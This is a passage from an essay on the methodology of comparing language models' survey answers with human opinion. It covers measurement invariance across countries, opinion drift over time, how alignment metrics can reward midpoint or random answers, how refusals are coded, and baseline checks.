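A second experiment in the study avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself. Chen and colleagues presented the same motions again, this time naming a party as the author. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions without a party's name and 52 when they are attributed to Vox, a Spanish far-right party, the effect is −8 points. Most of the models were less likely to support motions attributed to conservative or far-right parties, and GPT-4o mini showed this effect strongly in all three countries. Because the baseline is the model's own vote on the same motion without a party's name,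 the choice of reference population does not affect the sign of the effect, and a habit of voting yes cannot explain it.

These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and several small open ones. They show that a lean can persist across countries, but not that current models have it. The test is also narrow, covering only three western European parliaments. The common map relies on experts rating the parties of countries they know, so a 5 in Norway need not mean the same as a 5 in Spain.

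### When equal scores mean different things

Survey researchers say a question has measurement invariance when people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. Without it, a difference between two national averages may come from how people use the scale.

A simple model of an answer shows what can go wrong:

answer = b + a × attitude

Suppose the average answer to a survey question in a country is *a* × attitude + *b*. Here *a* is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude the question is meant to measure, and *b* is the shift from other causes, such as a habit of agreeing politely or a translation that sounds milder than the original. If two countries have the same average attitude, 2, and *a* is 1 in both, but *b* is 1 in the first and 1.6 in the second, their average answers are 3 and 3.6. A language model that answers 3.3 is then 0.3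 above the first country's average and 0.3 below the second's, even though both countries have the same average attitude.

Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance:

- **Configural:** the same questions belong together in every country.
- **Metric:** *a* is also the same, so a given change in attitude moves the answers equally far.
- **Scalar:** *b* is the same as well.

Comparing national averages requires all three. To test for them, researchers fit a statistical model to several countries at once and check whether the fit gets much worse when they force *a*, and then *b*, to be equal in every country.

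The World Values Survey, the source of most cultural maps of AI, does poorly on such tests. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Alemán and Woods, who found that the survey's value scales lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. A short questionnaire on basic values in the European Social Survey has done better, with good evidence of metric invariance. Metric invariance is enough to compare how values relate to age or education, but not to compare averages.

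The gambling example has similar problems. Pew asked Americans whether gambling is "morally wrong" and everyone else whether it is "morally unacceptable". Most Americans answered online, Germans by telephone and Indians face to face, and people may be less willing to defend gambling to a stranger in their home. Pew also let people answer that gambling is not a moral issue, as 43% of Australians did. People in different countries may draw the line between "acceptable" and "not a moral issue" in different places. These differences could easily explain the 3-point gap between Americans and Germans, but are unlikely to explain the 54-point gap between Americans and Indians.

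Comparing a language model with people requires the same test, because the model's answers must mean what people's answers mean. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer questions from the European Social Survey as people from 30 countries. When the prompt gave the scale only as a range of numbers, one model ranked the countries backwards on some questions, apparently because it had the scale reversed. Describing the two ends in words fixed this. Without that fix, a comparison with national averages could have put the model on the wrong side of them.

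Small changes to a question's wording can also make the answers less reliable. One of Nguyen and Ahmad's models often refused to say how important God is in its life, so at first they asked about "the role of God" instead. The new wording made this the least reliable of their ten questions, and its reliability improved when they restored the original. They recommend keeping the survey's exact words, but this doesn't help when a question has no equivalent for a machine, such as how proud people are of their nationality.

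### A moving public and a fixed model

National averages change, while a model's answers stay roughly the same until its developer updates it. The reported position can therefore change for two reasons:

change in reported position = change in the model's answer − change in the reference point

Pew's question on divorce shows how large the second part can be. Suppose a model calls divorce morally unacceptable in 56% of its replies, and this rate never changes.

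| Country | Public, 2013 | Model's distance | Public, 2025 | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 59% | −3 | 30% | +26 |
| India | 53% | +3 | 65% | −9 |

Compared with Pew's 2013 survey results, the model was slightly more lenient than Kenyans and slightly stricter than Indians. Compared with the 2025 results, it was stricter than Kenyans and more lenient than Indians. (Pew's earlier Indian survey ran into the winter of 2013–14.) A Kenyan headline saying the chatbot had become more conservative would have been wrong, because Kenyans' views had changed, not the model's.

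No single correction for the passage of time would work, because publics do not all move in the same direction. Disapproval of divorce fell in half of the 22 countries Pew surveyed in both years. According to Axios' *How views on homosexuality vary around the world* (2020), the share of Indians who said society should accept homosexuality rose from 15% to 37% between 2013 and 2019. India therefore became more permissive on this question while becoming stricter on another. In Greece, acceptance fell from 53% to 48%.

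Daryani and colleagues used surveys from about 1999 to 2023 to track 40 countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Ten moved steadily in one direction, four barely moved, and six clearly reversed direction, including India, Japan and South Korea. The other 20 showed no clear pattern. A researcher who estimated today's average by extending the latest trend would have been wrong about the countries that reversed.

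A change of question can also look like a change of opinion. In 2019, Pew asked Americans to choose between saying that homosexuality "should be accepted by society" and that it "should not be accepted by society" (Pew Research Center, 2020). 72% chose the first, so at most 28% chose the second. In 2025, 39% called homosexuality morally wrong. A person can think something wrong and still want society to accept it, so the gap of at least 11 points does not by itself show that disapproval rose.

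Models' knowledge of national opinion also seems to be out of date. Without naming a year, Daryani and colleagues asked four models from 2026 to estimate how the people of each country would answer. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the survey that each estimate most resembled was on average 4.5 years older than the country's latest survey. The average gap was 7.0 years for Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus in between. Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference.

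These lags are probably somewhat too large, because an estimate can resemble the latest survey or an older one but never a later one, so random errors can only lengthen the average lag. The figures also describe the models' estimates of opinion in each country, not the models' own opinions. They still matter to a developer who tries to match local opinion by telling a chatbot to answer as local people would. If the country's latest survey dates from 2018, a chatbot with a seven-year lag would express the opinions of 2011.

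Drift in public opinion is awkward for anyone who thinks a model should match its public. By that rule, a Kenyan chatbot should have cut its disapproval of divorce by about half between 2013 and 2025, even if nobody had offered a new argument about divorce. People who value representation can accept this, since parliaments also change with public opinion, but it is harder to explain for people who hoped the average would show which answer is right.

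### Reporting one result against several populations

An author can deal with most of these problems by reporting the same result against several named populations, with a reason for each. Here is how such a report could look for the hypothetical model and gambling:

We asked the model Pew's question about gambling 1,000 times in June 2026, using Pew's wording and answer options. It called gambling morally unacceptable in 60% of its replies. With five rewordings of the instructions, that share was between 56% and 63%. All the survey figures are from 2025.

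| Population | Reason for including it | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | The developer is American | 29% | +31 |
| German adults | The model is on sale there | 32% | +28 |
| Brazilian adults | The model is on sale there | 61% | −1 |
| Indian adults | Most of its users live there | 83% | −23 |
| Average of the four countries | To describe a typical market | 51% | +9 |
| Average of their people | To describe a typical person | 70% | −10 |

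The model condemns gambling more often than American and German adults and less often than Indian adults. These conclusions hold for every wording we tried. We cannot say whether it is stricter than Brazilian adults, because their figure lies within the range of the model's answers. Whether it is stricter than the public of these four countries combined depends on whether we give equal weight to each country or to each person. We take no position on how often the model should condemn gambling.

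The range of 56 to 63% matters as much as the populations. With 1,000 replies, chance alone would move the result by only about 3 points either way, but rewording the instructions can move it much more. On the question about homosexuality, 25 of 29 rewordings changed the answer Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given to the first version. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore want researchers to fix their instructions in advance, report at least one alternative, and never publish a position without its uncertainty.

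Authors should choose the populations in advance as well. Someone who listed only the United States, Germany and Sweden (where 32% condemn gambling) could truthfully write that the model is stricter than the public in every country examined. The column of reasons makes such selective listing harder, because a reader who knows that most of the model's users live in India will ask why India is missing.

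## When a high alignment score reflects middling or random answers

Even with a well-chosen reference population, a model can get a high alignment score without sharing people's opinions, either by staying in the middle of every scale or by answering at random. Which of these scores higher depends on how the researcher measures the distance between the model's answers and people's answers.

### Closeness to individuals

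One method compares the model's answer with each person's answer and averages the distances. Suppose 40, 10, 0, 10 and 40% of a population choose options 1 to 5 on whether the government should reduce income differences. A model that always answers 3 is two steps from 80% of these people and one step from the rest, so its average distance is 1.8. Wightman and colleagues, whose European study came up earlier, divide the distance by the number of options and subtract the result from 1:

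always 3: 1 − 1.8 / 5 = 0.64

always 1, or always 5: 1 − 2.0 / 5 = 0.60

Nobody in this population chose 3, yet it scores higher than either of the answers that 80% of people gave.

This happens because the average distance is smallest at the median, the point with half the population on each side. Moving the model's answer from 1 to 2 brings it one step closer to 60% of people and one step further from 40%, so the average distance falls by 0.2. Moving it from 2 to 3 brings it closer to half of them and further from the other half, so the average stays the same. Options 2, 3 and 4 therefore tie for the best score. In a population that mostly agrees, the median lies with the majority and the midpoint has no such advantage. If 5, 5, 10, 20 and 60% of people choose options 1 to 5, always answering 5 scores 0.85, while always answering 3 scores 0.69.

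Squaring the distances favors middling answers even more. In the divided population, a model that always answers 3 gets a squared-distance score of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one that always answers 1 gets 0.54. Barmettler squares the distances when comparing models with Swiss parties, and notes that this may slightly inflate agreement with centrist parties, whose members give moderate answers. When Barmettler repeated the comparison with plain distances, each model's ranking of the parties stayed almost the same, so the squaring did not produce those results.

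### Closeness to a distribution

OpinionQA avoids this problem by comparing whole response distributions, but its formula can give a high score to a model that gives every option the same probability. Turning the divided population into a uniform one requires moving 10% of people one step inward from each end and another 10% two steps. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 2 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.6, and the alignment score is 1 − 0.6 / 4 = 0.85.

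The table gives the scores of four ways of answering, measured against the divided population. For models that vary their answers, the first column is an average over all their replies.

| How the model answers | Closeness to individuals | OpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1, or always 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Always 3 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Every option equally often | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| In the same proportions as the population | 0.61 | 1.00 |

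A model that reproduces the population's answers exactly gets a perfect OpinionQA score, but it does worse on closeness to individuals than a model that always picks the middle answer. Researchers who want a model to reflect the range of opinion should therefore not use closeness to individuals. The OpinionQA score is also flawed, because a model that answers without reading the question gets 0.85.

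The uniform answerer scores much lower against the population in which 60% choose option 5. The distance there is 1.25, so the score is 1 − 1.25 / 4 = 0.69. The model has no opinions, and the 0.16 difference between its two scores comes entirely from how much the members of the other population disagree with one another. If that population were the young of a country and this one the old, a researcher might still report that the model represents the young better.

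### An experiment with census questions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) showed in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that early models often behaved much like this. In the 2024 revision, they gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

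People's answers to some census questions are much more evenly spread than their answers to others. They split almost equally on the question about their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers were about as evenly spread on one question as on another, which suggested that the content hardly mattered. Instead, all the models were biased toward or against the option labelled A, and small models often chose it almost every time. Depending on the order of the two options in the question about sex, GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

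To remove this effect, the researchers presented the options in many orders and averaged the results. The base models' answers became almost perfectly uniform, whatever the question or model size. Tuned models varied more, but every model's answers were still closer to uniform than to those of the US population or any state. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

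Averaging over the order of the answer options can make a model that always picks A look uniform, and can also place it at the origin of the Political Compass. The census is also an odd test of values. A language model has no sex and cannot give birth, so spreading its probability evenly is a reasonable response to questions that do not apply to it.

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for some of the models with the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Again, the models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. This offers a simpler explanation for some of the results of Santurkar and colleagues, who found base models closest to people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. These groups have the most evenly spread answers within their categories. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom the models represented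 poorly, have the least evenly spread answers within theirs.

OpenAI's ada, the smallest of the nine models, had the highest OpinionQA scores with both Republicans (0.805) and Democrats (0.804), though it was 500 times smaller than davinci. The least capable model is unlikely to have understood both parties best. It more likely scored well because it tended to spread its probability over the options.

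Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that the same labelling and ordering biases could explain why tuned models shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people. Their evidence for this claim is weaker. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when the order of the options changed, and later studies using different methods also found models closer to richer and more educated people.

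### Current models have a different problem

Current commercial models do not usually choose answers uniformly at random. Wightman and colleagues collected 20 replies to each question from each model. On average, about one of Claude Opus 4.7's 20 replies differed from its most common answer, compared with about two for GPT-5.5 and about five for DeepSeek V4, which varied the most. A model choosing at random among five options would differ from its most common answer in most of its replies.

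Most studies of open models have similar results. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a six-item questionnaire on how far people insist on the best option. Without a description of a person to imitate, the model put 60% of its answers on the midpoint and never used options 2 or 4. Lee and Wang measured the spread of answers by their entropy, which is 0 bits if all the answers are the same and 2.32 bits if five options are equally common. The entropy was 1.24 bits for the model and 2.20 for real people, so here the people's answers, not the model's, were close to uniform.

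*SocioBench* (2025) found exceptions when it compared four models with real respondents on questions about family and health. Most of the models chose the most popular answer even more often than people did, but Alibaba's Qwen3-32B tended to spread its answers more evenly.

How researchers ask a model also affects the spread of its answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared two methods on 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group. When a model simulated individuals, the standard deviation of its answers was too small by 0.423 on average. When it stated the whole distribution, the standard deviation was too large by 0.042, and the result was closer to the human distribution in 77% of cases.

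None of these studies repeats the census experiment, so they cannot show exactly when its result stopped holding. But its warning still applies, in the opposite direction, to models that concentrate their answers. A model that always answers 5 has an OpinionQA score of 0.81 with the population in which 60% choose 5 and 0.50 with the divided one, so it appears to represent people who agree with one another. *SimBench* (2025) found this pattern in a large set of survey questions, where tuned models were generally more accurate when people agreed and base models when they disagreed. A comparison between groups can therefore still reflect how much people within each group disagree.

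### The midpoint test in Europe

In August 2026, Wightman and colleagues at Ghent University published the most thorough recent check for middling answers. On the questions that every model answered, average scores across the 30 countries ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 and one version of Mistral Medium 3.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers suspected that some of the differences came from how people use a scale. Some groups often choose "strongly agree", while others with similar opinions choose "agree". The researchers first measured the average distance of each person's answers from the midpoint. For some models, people with milder answers had clearly higher alignment scores, as one would expect if those models tended to give answers near the middle.

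They then calculated the scores of an imaginary model that always picks the exact centre of the scale. This model has no opinions, so any difference between its scores with two groups must come from how strongly the groups answer. Its scores did differ between groups, but not in the main pattern, in which the real models were closer to richer, more educated and less religious people. The authors conclude that answering style may contribute to the results for some groups but cannot explain the main findings.

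Mistral Large and a Claude Opus model tend to answer at the midpoint. The Claude model is Opus 4.7 in the main text but Opus 4.6 in the appendix. These three models have the three highest scores in the study, so the inconsistency makes little difference to the concern that a high score can reflect middling answers.

The paper's test supports its comparison of groups but gives little support to a comparison of models. On a five-option question, nobody is more than two steps from the midpoint, so under the paper's formula an imaginary model that always answers at the midpoint scores at least 1 − 2 / 5 = 0.60 with everyone. The minimum is about 0.58 with six options and 0.55 with eleven. Across the whole questionnaire, this model could hardly score below 0.58, even if every respondent chose an end of every scale. Real people give milder answers, so a model with no opinions would almost certainly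 have scored higher than GPT-5.5, which scored 0.581.

A company could therefore raise a model's score in such a study by making its answers vaguer. The paper does not encourage a ranking. Resampling the models' replies changed the scores noticeably but left the differences between groups stable, and the paper says that a specific score "does not carry much meaning". DeepSeek V4's most common answer changed at least once on 23 of 45 questions in these resamples.

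A midpoint answer can also be a considered view. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of saving lives in different countries. Earlier research had forced it to choose and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found similar preferences on a four-point scale without a neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. On this question, the midpoint means that lives count equally wherever people live, a moral position that many people hold firmly. Researchers cannot distinguish this view from evasion by counting midpoint answers, so they also have to look at what the middle option means.

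### How coding rules create moderates

Some answers fall in the middle of a scale because researchers assign them a middle value. Surveys often list an option such as "neither" last, after the ordered ones. If a question offers "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad", numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would put "neither" further from "very good" than "very bad" is. Santurkar and colleagues instead give such options the average of the other values, so "neither" becomes 1.5.

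The rule is sensible for this question, but it treats everyone who chooses "neither" as a moderate. It also makes hedging a safe choice for a model. If 40% of people say "very good", 40% "very bad" and 20% "neither", a model that always answers "neither" is 0.4 away from them on average, while one that always says "very good" is 0.5 away. Some questions in OpinionQA also offer "not sure", and applying the same rule to that option would count people who don't know as moderates.

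Researchers also need a rule for scoring refusals. OpinionQA leaves them out, which avoids pulling a model toward the centre but can make a few stray answers look like a firm opinion. If a model gives 90% of its probability to refusing, 8% to "support" and 2% to "oppose", its recorded distribution is 80% support and 20% oppose.

Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model had refused every time, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions. Without these questions, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.607 to 0.581, while Claude Opus 4.7's hardly changed. Dropping questions that some third model may have refused therefore widened the gap between these two models from 0.139 to 0.164.

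Filling the gaps with the midpoint has the most direct effect. In the Swiss study, legislators answered each policy question with 0, 25, 75 or 100. Barmettler gave a model's unreadable answers a value of 50, which no legislator could choose. Suppose that the questions all run in the same direction, with 100 as the left-wing answer, and that a model's readable answers average 80. If a quarter of its answers are unreadable, its recorded average is:

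0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5

The model's distance from the midpoint shrinks from 30 points to 22.5, although it gave no moderate answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 83.6% of the questions. If its readable answers had matched this model's, its average would have been about 55, and it would have looked almost perfectly centrist.

Barmettler guarded against this by excluding models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Barmettler also tried coding missing answers as 0, 25, 75 and 100 instead of 50, and the models still differed significantly from the average legislator each time. The general finding is therefore hard to attribute to the coding rule, though the exact position of a model with many missing answers still depends on it.

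### Checks that expose these effects

The simplest check is to report the scores of a midpoint-only model and a uniform answerer next to those of the real models. Researchers need no extra data for this, only the survey results they already have. For a distribution measure, they can then calculate how much of the possible improvement over uniform answering a model achieves:

improvement = (model score − uniform score) / (1 − uniform score)

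If a model scores 0.88 with the divided population, where uniform answering scores 0.85, it gains 0.03 out of a possible 0.15, or 20%. With the other population, where uniform answering scores 0.69, the same 0.88 would be about 61% of the possible gain. Separate baselines for each group also show when a model seems to represent one group better only because that group's answers are more evenly spread.

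Baselines called "random" can differ in an important way. Santurkar and colleagues describe one that picks a single option at random for each question. If it puts all its probability on that option, its average score with the divided population is only 0.53, compared with 0.85 for the uniform answerer. A model could easily beat the first baseline and still score below the second.

Baselines can also use the survey data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' predictions of survey answers with those of simple methods, such as predicting the population's overall distribution for everyone. On every measure of error in its main comparison, the models at best tied with the baseline and usually did worse. Similarly, *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models' average purchase quantities looked realistic in shopping decisions, but none predicted the distribution better than a baseline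 that ignored the details of the offer.

Randomising the order of the options reveals models that respond to an option's position or letter. For ordered answers, researchers can present the scale forwards and backwards instead of shuffling it, because a scale from "agree" to "disagree" makes little sense out of order. Khan and colleagues did this with five leading models of the time, on 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They also varied whether the models replied with a number or with the words of the option. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers who average over the orders should also report how often the answer stayed the same across them.

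None of these checks shows whether a model's opinions occur in the same combinations as people's. Suppose half a population supports only higher taxes and the other half supports only looser gun laws. A model that answers each question by tossing a coin matches both distributions perfectly and gets an alignment score of 1. But a quarter of the people it simulates want both policies and a quarter want neither, so half of them hold a combination of views that nobody in the population holds. Comparing the correlations between items would reveal the mismatch.

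*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using the World Values Survey and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The researchers tried to make the model answer like ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, either by instructing it to take the group's perspective or by using versions trained on posts from online forums for those groups. The trained versions generally matched people's answers to single questions better. The researchers then calculated how the groups' average answers to each pair of questions varied together, and compared that pattern with the human one. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the trained versions scored 0.090 and the instructed model scored 0.158. Two random halves of the human data matched at 0.999, and data with the links between questions scrambled scored about 0, so both methods were much closer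 to scrambled data than to people.

Larger models can do better when they have more information about each person. Lee and Wang gave three open models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them complete another as that person. Across 139 pairs of questionnaires, the strength of the link between the two questionnaires in the simulated answers correlated at 0.70 to 0.73 with its strength in the human answers. The models were much worse at reproducing a particular person's score, with average correlations of 0.15 to 0.21. This check can test a claim that a model represents a population, but it cannot be used on a single set of default answers, because the model must answer in the role of many different people or groups.
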